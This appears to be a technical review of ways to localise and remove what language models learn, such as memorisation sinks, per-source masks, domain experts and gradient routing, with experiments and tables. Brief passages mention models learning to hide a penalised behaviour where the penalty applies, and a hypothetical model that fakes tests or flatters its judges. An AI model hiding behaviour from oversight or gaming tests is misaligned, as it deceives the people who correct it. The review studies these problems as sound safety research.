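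By contrast, updates from other texts had almost no effect, on average, on passages that the models had memorised after five or fewer appearances. In the formulas above, this corresponds to an ε close to zero, which makes the two lines equal. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect sinks to draw such passages out of the shared neurons. A private address that appears in only two documents might be such a passage, but the experiments on Memorization Sinks did not include passages that rare. Eichin and colleagues examined only 32 passages of each type and simulated the updates instead of recording the original ones, so the difference between the two types needs confirmation.

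#### What the experiments found

In the test with 100 repeated stories, an ordinary model learned to predict them almost perfectly. In the model with sinks, switching the sinks off raised the loss on those stories to about 66% of the loss in a model that had not memorised them, so the shared neurons had kept some of the memorised text. On new stories, the model with its sinks off did about as well as the ordinary model and better than a model trained without the repeated stories, so it had kept something general that it learned from them.

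Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 and 2 billion tokens of mostly web text, to which they added 5,000 repeated children's stories. Under ordinary training, the loss was far lower on the repeated stories than on new ones. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of this gap, and more of it when the stories appeared 20 times. The loss on new stories was about as low as under ordinary training, and at least as low as in a model that saw each story only once. A developer with little text on a subject could therefore repeat that text and get much of the benefit with less memorisation.

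However, up to half of the gap remained, which is a lot if the aim is to keep a model from reproducing private text. The larger model was also trained on only about one token per parameter, far fewer than developers normally use, so the experiment does not show how well the sinks would work after long training.

Memorization Sinks fail if too many sinks run at once or if copies of a document often get different identifiers. In small models, the sinks still isolated memorised text, but the loss on new text exceeded that of an ordinary model of the same size by more than it did in larger models. This may be because the finished model has to work without its sinks, and a small model has few neurons to spare.

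### One removable mask for each source

The Memorization Sinks method switches off everything the sinks have stored, including rare facts that users may want. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) changes the method so that a developer can remove one source, such as an article, and keep the others. In these models, called NULLs, each source has its own sinks, which stay available after training. For each new prompt, the model activates the sinks of the source whose text is most similar. To remove a source, the developer blocks its mask, and the model activates the sinks of the next most similar source instead.

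A later experiment used a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each MLP layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of the sinks. On average, two articles therefore shared just over one sink per layer, far fewer than the 110 or so shared by any two stories in the earlier experiments. Each sink was used by about 75,000 articles.

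Ghosal and colleagues measured what the model knew by comparing the probability it gave to a question's correct answer with the probability it gave to plausible wrong ones. When they switched off an article's sinks, the model mostly lost the facts that appeared only in that article and kept those that other articles also mentioned. A few facts found only in that article survived, but a model retrained without the article could also predict them, apparently by inferring them from related material. Two common methods that alter a model after training damaged the shared facts about as fast as they removed the facts unique to the article.

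They also trained a model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, treating the books as one source. With the books' sinks turned off, the model had the same loss on the books as a model that had never seen them, and it resisted extraction with specially optimised prompts about as well. In a relearning test on part of the books, the two models improved at the same rate, whereas fine-tuning undid a standard unlearning method within 10 steps.

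NULLs appear to lose little general ability. On four benchmarks, they averaged 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size. But these tests may be too hard for such small models to reveal much. On Winogrande, where guessing would score 50%, NULLs scored 53% and the ordinary model 51%.

Withholding a mask leaves the sinks' weights in the model, so anyone who has the weights and the article's title could generate the mask again and restore the knowledge. Ghosal and colleagues note that a developer can instead permanently set the article's sinks to zero, but their experiments test only the withheld mask. Permanent deletion would also affect other articles. Each deletion removes 1.25% of the pool, so after 100 deletions of unrelated articles, about 72% of the sinks would be gone, along with much of what the model learned from the remaining articles. With a fixed pool of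 this size, permanent deletion therefore suits only a small number of requests. The developer must also have defined the sources before training, and nobody has yet shown that the separation survives later fine-tuning.

*Models Designed to Forget* (2026) describes MUNKEY, a related design for image classifiers that avoids the overlap by giving each training image its own key, which the developer can delete. In *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) object that deleting a key does not guarantee that the remaining weights are independent of the image. The same objection applies to NULLs, because their shared neurons have learned from every article, including those a developer later removes. Only experiments can show how much of any one article these neurons retain.

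## Masks chosen by task, domain or meaning

Masks tied to single documents suit memorised text, but a mask meant to confine a habit or skill has to depend on something that many documents share, such as their task, source or meaning. Researchers designed most such masks to stop a network from losing old skills while it learns new ones, so their experiments mostly measure how much one task disturbs another. They seldom remove a region to see what the network can no longer do.

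### One random mask for each task

When a network learns several tasks in turn, each new task tends to overwrite weights that earlier tasks depend on, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018), in *Alleviating Catastrophic Forgetting Using Context-Dependent Gating and Synaptic Stabilization*, tried to prevent this with context-dependent gating. For each task, they picked 80% of the hidden units at random and set their activations to zero during training and testing on that task, so that only the other 20% were active and learned.

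They tested the method on 100 versions of the MNIST digit task. Each version applied its own fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image, so the network had to learn to recognise the digits again. The table gives the average accuracy over all the versions learned so far. Weight stabilisation is an older method that penalises changes to weights that earlier tasks depend on.

| Method | After 10 tasks | After 100 tasks |
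|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.5% | 19.1% |
| Task masks alone | 97.1% | 61.4% |
| Weight stabilisation alone | 97.0% | 82.3% |

The masks worked well for 10 tasks and poorly for 100, because small overlaps between masks accumulate. A weight between the two hidden layers can change only when both units it connects are active, which happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of tasks. Later training has changed about 31% of the weights that the first task used in that layer after nine more tasks, and about 98% after 99 more.

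Combining the masks with stabilisation raised accuracy after 100 tasks to 95.4%. Stabilisation protects the weights in the overlaps, while the masks leave more weights free to change for new tasks because no earlier task relies on them heavily. Over 500 tasks, the combination reached 90.7%, compared with 54.9% for stabilisation alone. A later review, *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024), concludes that context-dependent gating alone performs worse than stabilisation but works very well alongside it.

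Accuracy was highest when the masks switched off between 80% and 87% of the units. Leaving more units active increased the overlap between tasks, while leaving fewer active reduced the capacity available to each task. Masse and colleagues also tried dividing the network into five non-overlapping parts, each learning 20 tasks. With stabilisation and an extra input that identified the task, this reached 93.1% accuracy, slightly less than the overlapping random masks.

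These masks would be a poor way to remove a task, because deleting one task's units would also delete about a fifth of the units that each other task uses. Applying the right mask also requires knowing which task the input belongs to. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) points out that methods of this kind often assume the task is known, and that inferring it from the input has proved difficult.

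### A sparse mask on an adapter

Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *LoRI*, applied task masks to the low-rank adapters of large language models. LoRA trains both of an adapter's matrices, A and B. LoRI fixes A at random values and trains only a tenth of the entries of B:

h = W₀x + (M ⊙ B)Ax

Here M is the task's mask, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. To choose M, Zhang and colleagues train all of B on the task and mark the 10% of entries with the largest absolute values across the whole model. They then reset B to zero and retrain only the marked entries. On Llama-3-8B, this leaves 4.4 million parameters to train, compared with 84 million for LoRA.

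To measure forgetting, they trained an adapter to refuse harmful requests, then trained the same adapter on a second task with that task's mask. The table shows how often the model refused harmful requests afterwards, with its score on the second task in brackets.

| Second task | LoRA | Fixed A, no mask | Fixed A and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 48.4% (87.1%) | 94.4% (87.2%) | 97.5% (86.6%) |
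| Mathematics | 94.7% (61.6%) | 96.6% (63.5%) | 96.9% (60.4%) |
| Programming | 89.4% (37.3%) | 92.5% (60.1%) | 94.4% (53.5%) |

The middle column shows that the mask made only a small contribution to keeping the two stages of training apart, although Zhang and colleagues give it the credit. After the language task, fixing A raised the refusal rate by 46 percentage points, and the mask added 3 more. The mask also lowered the score on every task used in the second stage, by almost 7 points in programming. The benchmark counts only refusals of harmful requests, so it does not measure whether the model had also begun to refuse harmless ones.

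The masks for different tasks overlapped in about 1% of entries. Two independent random masks that each keep 10% of entries would overlap just as much, since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Choosing the largest entries for each task therefore separated the tasks no better than choosing entries at random.

Zhang and colleagues also trained four adapters separately and merged them into one model. The merged model answered 55.8% of the mathematics problems correctly without masks and 45.2% with them. Each adapter had its own random A. Large independent random matrices are almost orthogonal, so the adapters respond to nearly unrelated directions in the input and interfere little with each other, whether or not they are masked.

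### One expert for each domain

In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) tested what a language model loses when the parameters assigned to one source of text are removed. The experiments with LoRI and context-dependent gating included no such removal test. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues gave every MLP layer eight experts, which are copies of the layer with separate weights, and assigned each expert to one source: court opinions, medical papers, computer science papers, Reddit comments, product reviews, web pages or one of two news collections.

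During training, each document's source label determines which expert processes all of its tokens. The other seven experts do not run and are not updated. The shared parameters, which include the attention heads and the vectors that represent the input tokens, are trained on all eight sources.

Gururangan and colleagues trained a small model, then disabled one expert at a time and measured perplexity on text from the source that expert was trained on. For comparison, they trained models on data that had old books in place of that source.

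| Source of the text | Expert available | Expert removed | Source never used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Reddit comments | 34.4 | 47.8 | 51.3 |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

On average, removing a source's expert raised the model's perplexity on that source about five sixths of the way to that of a model never trained on it. The experts therefore probably held most of what the model learned from only one source. Some may remain in the shared attention heads, and Gururangan and colleagues warn that disabling an expert does not guarantee that the model has forgotten the text that expert was trained on. Perplexity also doesn't show how fast the model could relearn that text.

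Strictly separating sources of text can worsen a model's predictions, because the sources overlap. In the largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters active at a time, separate experts lowered perplexity on product reviews to 12.6, from 14.0 for an ordinary model. But they raised it on Reddit comments, from 28.4 to 30.6, and on web pages and one of the news collections. The average over all eight sources was the same for both models. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that text resembling other sources benefits from parameters trained on all the sources.

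They recovered much of this benefit by mixing the experts once training was complete. The model estimates how likely the text so far is to have come from each source, using Bayes' rule:

weight of expert j ∝ probability that expert j gives to the text so far × prior weight of source j

It then combines the experts' outputs in these proportions. For Reddit comments, the Reddit expert received about 80% of the weight, the web expert 11% and a news expert 8%. Mixing lowered the average perplexity on sources seen in training from 13.8 to 13.4. On eight unseen sources, the average was 17.0 with mixing, compared with 21.1 for the best single expert for each source and 17.8 for the ordinary model.

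Mixing experts improves generalisation but makes it harder to confine a behaviour to one expert. If the web and news experts help to predict Reddit comments, the model keeps some of that ability after the Reddit expert is removed. Labelling documents by source can also put several behaviours in the same expert. Removing the Reddit expert to stop a model from insulting people would remove everything else that only this expert had learned.

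Adding a source is easier. Gururangan and colleagues copy the expert that best fits the new text and train only the copy. The rest of the model doesn't change, so training can't erase what the existing parts have learned. After they added eight experts, perplexity fell from 17.0 to 12.5 on the eight new sources and stayed at 13.4 on the old ones. DEMix needs labels for its training documents, though, and it confines a topic poorly when many labels are missing.

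### Gates learned from the input

A model can also learn when to use part of an adapter, without any labels for tasks or domains. Zindari, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Adapt*, do this with a method called DISeL. A LoRA adapter of rank r is the sum of r simple parts, known as rank-one parts. Each measures how far the layer's input x points in one direction, a, and adds a matching multiple of a fixed vector, b, to the output. DISeL multiplies each part by a gate:

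h = W₀x + g₁(x) × b₁(a₁·x) + … + gᵣ(x) × bᵣ(aᵣ·x)

gᵢ(x) = σ(wᵢ·x + cᵢ)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so the gates form a soft mask that can take any value in that range. In the experiments with large models, each cᵢ starts at −3, which leaves the gates almost closed, at about 0.05. Training opens a gate if doing so lowers the loss.

Zindari and colleagues justify the gates with a linear example. Suppose half of all inputs come from a new task and need a correction Mx, while the other half come from pretraining and need none. If the two groups of inputs vary in the same way around zero, the best fixed correction is ½Mx. New-task inputs then get half the correction they need, and pretraining inputs get a correction they don't need.

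If the correction can depend on the input, the best one is Mx multiplied by the probability that x belongs to the new task. If inputs from the new task and other inputs follow normal distributions with the same covariance but different means, this probability has exactly the form of the gate σ(w·x + c). In practice, fine-tuning data come only from the new task, so the gates are not trained to close on other inputs. The model relies on the gates starting out nearly closed.

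DISeL reduced forgetting in experiments by Zindari and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on mathematics and tracked its average score on 14 tests of other abilities. With DISeL, the score stayed within about half a percentage point of the original model's at every adapter rank from 16 to 256. With LoRA, it fell by about one point at rank 16 and about five at the largest ranks. DISeL reached around 60% on the mathematics test, which was competitive with LoRA. AdaLoRA, which lacks DISeL's gates, forgot as little as DISeL but learned the mathematics less well.

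The gates only partly distinguished the new task from other text. In the middle layers of the mathematics model, they averaged 0.41 on mathematics, 0.32 on program code and 0.18 on general text. Part of this difference may come from formatting, since the mathematics examples used the same template as the fine-tuning data and the general text did not. The gates were hardly selective in a Mistral 7B model fine-tuned on programming, where the corresponding averages were 0.22 on code, 0.24 on mathematics and 0.19 on general text.

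DISeL therefore makes an adapter less disruptive without giving each behaviour its own parts. A developer can switch off the whole adapter, as with ordinary LoRA, but removing one of several behaviours would require parts that open only for that behaviour.

### Does it matter which parameters a mask selects?

LoRI runs a full round of training to choose each mask, which may be unnecessary. Damirchi, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) compared chosen masks with random ones in *The Quest for Winning Tickets in Low-Rank Adapters*, using CLIP, a model that links images with text. They adapted CLIP to seven image classification tasks with at most 16 labelled images per class.

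For each layer, they ranked the rows and columns of the pretrained weight matrix by their contribution to the matrix's main directions. They then removed the lowest-ranked ones until the model lost 10% of its original accuracy on the task. The number that remained determined how much of the layer's adapter they trained. They compared training the highest-ranked part of the adapter, a random part with the same expected size, and everything outside the highest-ranked part.

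| Part of the adapter trained | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All of it (ordinary LoRA) | 81.42% |
| Highest-ranked part | 81.48% |
| Random part with the same expected size in each layer | 81.78% |
| Everything except the highest-ranked part | 81.08% |

The averages differ by less than one percentage point. The inverted masks in the last row left more parameters trainable than the chosen masks did, which may have raised their accuracy. Even so, they were clearly worse than random masks on one dataset, pictures of aircraft models (51.9% accuracy compared with 54.6%). Damirchi and colleagues conclude that the number of parameters trained in each layer matters more than which ones are trained.

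An experiment with LoRI fits this conclusion. Zhang and colleagues measured 62.7% accuracy on mathematics problems when they kept the largest 10% of entries across the whole model, which lets some layers keep more than others, and 60.5% when they kept the largest 10% within each matrix.

Damirchi and colleagues measured each adapter's accuracy on the task they trained it for, so their results do not show how well random masks separate tasks. But if many different selections of parameters work equally well, a developer can choose among them mainly to keep behaviours separate. The important choices are then which inputs share a mask and how much that mask overlaps with the masks of other inputs.

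### Semantic dropout masks

guydar proposes computing the mask from the meaning of the text, which makes both choices automatic. This is meant to let a developer find a behaviour that nobody had thought of before training. Labels for tasks or domains can't do this, because someone has to define the categories in advance. guydar calls the idea "somewhat vague and theoretic" and reports no experiments.

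#### How the model would compute and use a mask

Training would have two stages. In the first, an ordinary transformer learns the basics of language from a small, clean set of texts, such as the BabyLM datasets. Its weights, W_frozen, then stay fixed. The second stage adds further weights, W_adapt, which all start at zero, and trains only these on a large general dataset. Behaviours learned in the first stage remain available for every input, but the method can't localise them.

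For each input x in the second stage, the model would proceed as follows.

1. An encoder turns the text into a vector, E(x). Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, as in the systems that search for passages relevant to a question.
2. The model multiplies this vector by a fixed random matrix R, which gives one number for each entry of the mask.
3. It turns each number into a 1 or a 0, depending on its size, and so obtains the mask M(x).
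4. It uses the following weights for the input:

W(x) = stop(W_frozen) + M(x) ⊙ W_adapt

As before, stop() marks a value that the backward pass treats as a constant. M(x) is a mask applied in the forward pass, so the model uses and updates only the adaptation parameters whose mask entry is 1.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar inputs similar codes. With a suitable encoder, changing a line break would leave most of the mask unchanged, whereas it would completely change an ordinary hash.

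The standard version of step 3 writes a 1 for every positive number and a 0 for every negative one. Two vectors at an angle θ then get the same value in any given entry with probability

1 − θ/180°

This is 89% at an angle of 20 degrees and 50% at 90 degrees, where the vectors have nothing in common. But this version switches on half the parameters, and guydar wants a far smaller fraction. The post says this is easy to fix but gives no details. One simple way is to write a 1 only for numbers above a high threshold. To activate one parameter in 10,000, the threshold must be about 3.7 standard deviations above the average.

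Such a high threshold makes the masks sensitive to small differences in meaning. Two texts whose vectors are 26 degrees apart would share about 36% of their active parameters, compared with about 2% at 60 degrees and 0.01% at 90 degrees.

Computing the masks could also require a lot of compute. With a billion adaptation parameters and an encoder that produces 1,000 numbers, step 2 takes a trillion multiplications for each input, about as much work as running a billion-parameter model on 1,000 tokens. Masking whole neurons or blocks of weights would take less compute.

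#### Isolation against capacity

Activating a smaller fraction of the parameters separates inputs better but leaves fewer parameters to learn from each input. The table gives the sizes for a billion adaptation parameters, with the overlap again equal to the square of the active fraction. The last column shows how much of an unrelated behaviour's region would be lost if a developer deleted 100 other behaviours' regions, each the size of one input's mask.

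| Fraction active | Parameters used by each input | Shared by two unrelated inputs | Lost after 100 unrelated deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 100,000 | 63% |

When 1 in 10,000 parameters is active, two unrelated inputs share almost none, but each input has only 100,000 parameters, which is very few. A rank-4 LoRA adapter for a single large matrix in GPT-3 has about as many. In a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, only about 1,700 entries would be active, or fewer than one for every two output neurons. When 1 in 100 is active, each input has 10 million parameters but shares 100,000 of them with any unrelated input.

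Damirchi and colleagues found that very sparse adapters can be enough for simple tasks. On each of four language tasks, they trained between 50,000 and 98,000 parameters of Llama 2 7B and roughly matched or beat an ordinary LoRA adapter with 4.2 million parameters. But Llama 2 had already learned most of what the tasks required during pretraining. In guydar's design, the frozen weights have learned only basic language, so the adaptation parameters would have to store nearly all of the model's world knowledge.

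Small overlaps would also add up, as they did over 100 tasks in the experiment by Masse and colleagues. If the training data contain a billion passages and each activates 1 in 10,000 parameters, every parameter learns from about 100,000 passages, most of them unrelated. A billion parameters can form only 10,000 non-overlapping sets of 100,000. A model that learns about more than 10,000 separate subjects would therefore have to reuse parameters, however well the encoder separated them.

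The NULL models, which give each Wikipedia article its own sinks, show that masks covering about 1% of the maskable neurons can work in a model with 1 billion parameters. But an article's sinks depend on its identity, so related articles share no more sinks than unrelated ones. This setup doesn't test whether masks based on meaning would gather a behaviour from many different texts into one region.

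#### Finding a behaviour after training

To find a behaviour in the trained model, the developer would collect a few examples of it, compute their masks and average them. A parameter active for 60 of 100 examples gets an average of 0.6. The developer would then keep every parameter whose average is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the behaviour but also more parameters that serve other purposes.

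Chance overlap is a minor problem here. Suppose 100 examples have nothing in common, and each activates 1 in 10,000 of a billion parameters. About 10 million parameters will be active for at least one example, but only about 160 for three or more. Even a threshold of 0.03 would therefore exclude almost all chance overlap.

Making sure that the remaining parameters hold the intended behaviour is much harder. If all 100 examples show a model faking tests in Python, they share a programming language and subject as well as the cheating. The averaged mask would include parameters for ordinary Python, and deleting them would damage honest programming. The mask could also leave out relevant parameters. A model might fake a test and flatter a customer because of the same tendency to please whoever judges it. If an encoder placed the two texts far apart, their masks would hardly overlap, and the averaged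 mask would miss what the two cases have in common.

guydar hopes that a developer could use the region to change the training data in retrospect. Ideally, given some examples to remove and others to add, the method would produce the same model as training on the altered data from the start. guydar calls this definition unrealistic but sees it as the direction in which to work. In practice, the developer could delete the region, or retrain it on different examples to see what the model would have learned from them.

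#### Leakage, lost transfer and a second mask

guydar names two main problems. The more troublesome form of leakage occurs between behaviours that appear together. If a text activates the parameters of both, each set learns while the other is running and may come to depend on it or store some of its information. Deleting one of them could then leave traces behind or harm the other. guydar argues that this problem is worse with gradient masks, because the whole network runs on every input.

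The other problem is lost transfer between related tasks. A developer can reduce leakage by making the masks more separate, but each behaviour then benefits less from what the model has learned about similar ones. Gururangan and colleagues saw this kind of loss when separate experts made their model worse at predicting Reddit comments and web pages.

As a remedy, guydar suggests two masks for each input. The narrow mask M(x) selects the parameters that run and learn. A broader mask C(x), which includes all of these, adds parameters that run but do not learn. In symbols, the weights become

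W(x) = stop(W_frozen + (C(x) − M(x)) ⊙ W_adapt) + M(x) ⊙ W_adapt

The narrow and broad masks would have separate encoders, because each requires a different measure of similarity. For a text about French contract law, the narrow mask might select parameters for that subject alone, while the broad mask adds parameters for law in general. The model could then use its general legal knowledge without storing details of French contracts in the general law parameters. Deleting the narrow region would leave the general knowledge intact, but deleting the general region would probably also damage the model's knowledge of French contracts.

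The second mask restores access to related knowledge, but it doesn't explain how the model would acquire that knowledge. People learn much of what they know about law in general from particular contracts and cases, and a language model probably does too. If each contract or case updates only its own narrow region, the general region is trained only on texts whose narrow masks include it, such as introductory textbooks. Widening the narrow masks would let more texts train the general region, but it would also increase leakage.

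## Masking gradients while the whole network runs

guydar's second mask would let some parameters run on an input without learning from it. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies this idea to the whole network, so a prediction can draw on everything the network has learned. In a 2024 talk, also called *Gradient Routing*, Alex Turner, who supervised the research, warned that penalising a behaviour may teach a model to keep it but stop showing it where the penalty applies. The researchers therefore let the network learn the behaviour and try to control where it does so.

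### The routed gradient

The backward pass works through a network one connection at a time. If a value v feeds directly into other values u₁, u₂ and so on, the gradient at v is the sum of the gradients at those values, each multiplied by how strongly v affects that value. Gradient routing adds a weight α to each connection:

g(v) = α₁ × g(u₁) × ∂u₁/∂v + α₂ × g(u₂) × ∂u₂/∂v + …

Here g is the routed gradient, which starts at 1 at the loss, and ∂u₁/∂v is the rate at which u₁ changes with v. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the gradient, and a fraction weakens it. A negative α reverses it, so the parameters behind that connection move in the direction that makes the prediction worse. The forward pass stays the same in every case.

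The developer could in principle choose a different α for every connection and every training example, but storing them all would take far too much memory. Cloud and colleagues instead sort the data into a few groups, such as forget data and retain data, and place masks on the outputs of a few layers. In PyTorch, a widely used programming library, each masked layer needs one extra line:

`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

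This is the gradient mask m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a), with `detach()` as the stop operation. The extra multiplications add negligible time to training.

### What a masked unit still learns

A network with two paths shows a gap in this kind of mask. The input x feeds two hidden units, a₁x and a₂x, and the output is a weighted sum of the two:

y = b₁a₁x + b₂a₂x

Suppose every weight is 0.5, the input is 1, the correct output is 1 and the loss is ½(y − 1)². Each path contributes 0.25, so the output y is 0.5 and the gradient at the output is −0.5. This training example is forget data and the second hidden unit is the reserved region, so a mask of 0 blocks the gradient at the first hidden unit.

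| Gradient for | Ordinary training | Mask on the first hidden unit |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −0.25 | 0 |
| b₁ | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| a₂ | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| b₂ | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| x, if an earlier layer computes it | −0.25 | −0.125 |

The mask stops a₁ from learning, as intended, but b₁ still learns. Its gradient is the output gradient times the first unit's activation, −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, and the mask changes neither number. If training continues in small steps until the output reaches 1, the first path contributes about 0.37, compared with 0.5 without a mask and 0.25 if neither of its weights could change. Ablating the second unit would therefore leave some of what the network learned from the forget data in place.

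In an MLP layer, b₁ corresponds to the weights that carry a neuron's activation back into the residual stream. Shilov and colleagues mask the parameters' gradients partly to close this gap. They also object to the effect in the last row of the table, because a blocked path no longer contributes to the gradients of earlier layers, which disrupts their training.

### Choosing the data and the region

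Cloud and colleagues compare choosing masks to choosing a network's architecture, which developers do partly by intuition and partly by trial. The region needs enough capacity to learn its share of the data. If the network would naturally use the same features for both groups of data, separating them may require strong additional pressure in training. If the developer plans to delete the region, the rest of the network has to work without it. The table lists the choices in their five main experiments.

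| Network | What sets the mask | Where the mask acts | Region that learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit autoencoder | The digit in the image | The 32 numbers that encode the image | Half of those numbers |
| Language model, 303 million parameters | Whether the next token is "California" | The residual stream in layers 6 to 18 | One dimension |
| Story model, 28 million parameters | How typical the token is of stories about trees | MLP layers in five of eight blocks | 64 added neurons per layer |
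| Language model, 0.7 billion parameters | Whether the token is one of 20 virology terms | MLP layers in eight of 20 blocks | 80 neurons per layer |
| Agent in a grid world | Which square the agent reached, if known | Two experts in the first layer | One expert |

They chose MLP neurons for the story and virology models because earlier research suggested that transformers store facts there. When they tried attention heads instead, ablation hurt the model's performance on retain data much more.

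### Splitting the code of an autoencoder

An autoencoder compresses an input into a short code and reconstructs the input from that code. The first experiment used MNIST digits and a code of 32 numbers. Images of 0 to 4 could train the encoder only through the top 16 numbers, and images of 5 to 9 only through the bottom 16. To further encourage separation of the digits, an L1 penalty pushed the numbers in the code towards zero, and a second penalty discouraged correlation between the two halves.

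To test the split, Cloud and colleagues trained another decoder, which they call a certificate, to reconstruct all ten digits from the bottom half alone. Its training did not affect the encoder. If this decoder cannot reconstruct the digits 0 to 4, the bottom half probably holds little information about them. The table gives the certificate's average error per pixel.

| How the autoencoder learned | Error on digits 0–4 | Error on digits 5–9 |
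|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing and both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Both penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| No routing or penalties | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Digits 5–9 only, no routing or penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Digits 5–9 only, with an L1 penalty but no routing | 0.27 | 0.11 |

With gradient routing, the certificate produced nearly the same blurred image for every digit from 0 to 4. A second certificate, trained on the top half, could reconstruct these digits but not the others.

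In the fourth row, an encoder that had never seen the digits 0 to 4 still generalised well enough for a decoder to reconstruct them accurately from its codes, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. Filtering the training data was therefore not enough to keep information about these digits out of the code. A penalty was also necessary, and in the last row, filtering with an L1 penalty achieved much of the separation without any masks.

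Gradient routing could also separate the digits when the masks applied to only one group. In this version, images of 0 to 4 trained the whole code, with a stronger penalty on the bottom half. The certificate's error was 0.23 on digits 0 to 4 and 0.13 on digits 5 to 9.

The clean split depended on carefully chosen settings. With other settings, the certificate usually still did worse on the digits 0 to 4, but its pictures of the two groups differed less clearly. Cloud and colleagues also split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, between two halves of an image classifier's internal representation. The classes separated well, but the classifier became significantly less accurate on new photographs. Brief checks suggested that the routing, not the penalty, caused this drop in accuracy.

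### One dimension for California

The second experiment tested whether masking based on a narrow label could localise what a model learns about a broader topic. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters on educational web pages. Whenever the next token was "California", masks in layers 6 to 18 blocked the gradient through every dimension of the residual stream except the first. In those layers, only weights that write to that dimension could learn from the prediction. The model trained on all other tokens as usual.

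A language model has an output vector for each token, and it predicts the tokens whose vectors best match the final state of the residual stream. After training, the vector for "California" was the one most closely aligned with the chosen dimension. Other spellings and fragments of the same word came next, followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento. None of these other tokens had a mask. The association was imperfect, since the 300 most closely aligned tokens also included "timeout", "villain" and "Jesus".

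The dimension also affected what the model wrote. With −30 added to it after layer 10, the model mentioned California in four of five sample passages, compared with none of five for the unchanged model. The steered text was often barely coherent, with sentences such as "California belongs to California State."

Changing this one number could therefore make the model write about California, and the number had also become linked to related words that were not labelled. This is an early example of what Cloud and colleagues call absorption, in which unlabelled examples also train the region that labelled examples trained. But they did not test what the model knew about California when this dimension was switched off, so the experiment does not show that the knowledge was confined to it.

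### Expand, Route, Ablate

The most detailed experiment did remove the region. Cloud and colleagues trained the story model on 400,000 children's stories, 21% of which were forget stories, about trees and forests. The method, called Expand, Route, Ablate, has three steps.

1. Expand: add 64 neurons to the MLP layer in each of the first five blocks.
2. Route: train on all the stories, but mask the gradients of the original neurons in those layers on tokens typical of the forget stories.
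3. Ablate: delete the added neurons, then repair the model by briefly fine-tuning it on 64 retain stories. One or two steps were usually enough.

The strength of the mask depends on how much more often a token appears in the forget stories than in the others. For "tree", the weight α on the original neurons is −0.75. "Bird" is about four times as common in the forget stories and has a weight of about 0.27. "Mom" has a weight of 0.99, so tokens of "mom" train the original neurons almost normally. The added neurons always have a weight of 1. The attention heads and the last three blocks have no masks and learn from every token.

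A weight of −0.75 not only keeps the original neurons from learning about trees but also trains them to make "tree" less likely, while the added neurons learn to make it more likely. Cloud and colleagues describe this as an internal tug of war. Deleting the added neurons might therefore leave a model that retains knowledge of trees but avoids the word. To check this, they compared the ablated model with one trained without the forget stories. On those stories, the ablated model did worse than the comparison model on tokens without special masks but better on the routed tokens, which is the opposite of what they would expect if it had merely learned to avoid the routed words. They call these measurements preliminary.

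#### Results with complete labels

The ablated model had a loss of 1.91 on new forget stories, compared with 1.47 for an ordinary model. On other stories its loss was 1.67, compared with 1.59. On average, it gave the correct tokens about 36% less probability than the ordinary model did on forget stories, and 8% less on other stories. A control model had the same added neurons but no masks, and deleting its neurons hardly affected it, so the masks had made the added neurons important.

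Cloud and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 4, 16 or 64 forget stories. The ablated model was almost as hard to retrain as the model that had never seen such stories. They also tested RMU, which trains the early layers of a finished model to turn forget data into a random internal vector while processing other data as before. Its effect largely disappeared after training on less than one batch of forget stories.

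The models' stories differed in a way that the average loss does not show. Given an opening about a big oak tree, the model trained without forget stories wrote fluently but treated the tree as a person who "was very shiny and bright, and his name was Bob." The ablated model wrote broken sentences, such as "So one day it got a yummy," but it also placed squirrels on a branch, so it had kept some associations with trees. A few sentences were broken even in an unrelated story about a kind girl. Ablation had therefore damaged the model's grammar, particularly in stories about trees, as well as its knowledge of trees.

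#### Results with missing labels

Filtering misses any forget story that isn't labelled, so the model can still learn about trees from it. Cloud and colleagues therefore labelled only a random share of the forget stories and treated the rest as retain data. They compared Expand, Route, Ablate with filtering, which trained a model without the labelled forget stories, after retraining both models on 64 forget stories. At every share below 100%, the forget loss was higher with Expand, Route, Ablate. With 60% of the forget stories labelled, it was 1.53, compared with 1.49 for filtering.

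The advantage is small, and each figure has a margin of error of 0.02. Part of the advantage may come from general damage to the model, since the method raised the loss on other stories by 0.08 when labels were complete. The result supports the idea that the added neurons absorb some of what the model learns from unlabelled stories, but does not show that they absorb most of it.

The comparison with DEMix supports the same idea. In the DEMix model, every MLP layer had one expert for labelled forget stories and another for everything else, and the developer deleted the first expert after training. When only some forget stories were labelled, this left the model with more knowledge of trees than Expand, Route, Ablate did. On an unlabelled story about trees, the forget expert does not run, so the other expert has to learn about trees. With gradient routing, the added neurons also run on that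 story, and if they already predict "tree" well, the other neurons have less to learn.

### Removing virology from a larger model

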